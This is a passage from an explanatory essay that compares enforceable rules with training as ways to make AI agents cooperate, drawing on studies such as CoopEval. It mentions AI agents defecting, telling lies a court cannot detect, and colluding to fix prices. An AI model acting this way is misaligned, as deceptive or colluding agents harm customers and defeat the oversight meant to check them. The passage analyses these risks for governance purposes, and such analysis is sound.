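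The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on whether language models help people deliberate. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion, which a well-drafted statement may not do.

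### Rules compared with training

Rules are often easier to introduce than training. A market's operators can write a contract once and keep it when new models arrive, whereas developers have to repeat the training for each new model and may fail, as Piche and colleagues did in some of their runs. Even a few instructions or a team lead made a large difference to some of the teams that Paliskara and colleagues studied.

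Rules need continuing enforcement. In *CoopEval*, the software tracked every move. If a court detected only half of all defections, the payment in the contract above would have to be more than 4 points, instead of more than 2, to deter a defector. No payment would be high enough to deter a kind of lie that the court could never detect, a weakness that rules share with trained reciprocity.

The greatest advantage of rules is that they can cover agents from different developers. Anthropic cannot train OpenAI's models, but a marketplace can require both companies' agents to accept the same contract. However, the marketplace has no authority over what agents do elsewhere. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues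 (2025) favor designing markets for agents over letting them emerge by accident, and suggest auctions as a fair way to divide resources. Training shapes only one developer's agents, but they keep the trained disposition even where there is no court or marketplace.

A bad rule is also more dangerous when it applies widely. Sellers could use an enforceable contract to fix prices, so customers need someone who can refuse to enforce it. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents collude.

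When no rule applies, agents have only their own abilities and inclinations. Training may not prepare them for an unfamiliar problem, but rules have a more basic gap, because they can enforce a better outcome only after the agents have found it. A contract could hold Ben to paying $8,400 at the end of the month, but only after one of the agents had thought to ask about the date. The agents in *CoopEval* never had to discover a better outcome, because their instructions listed every possible payoff.
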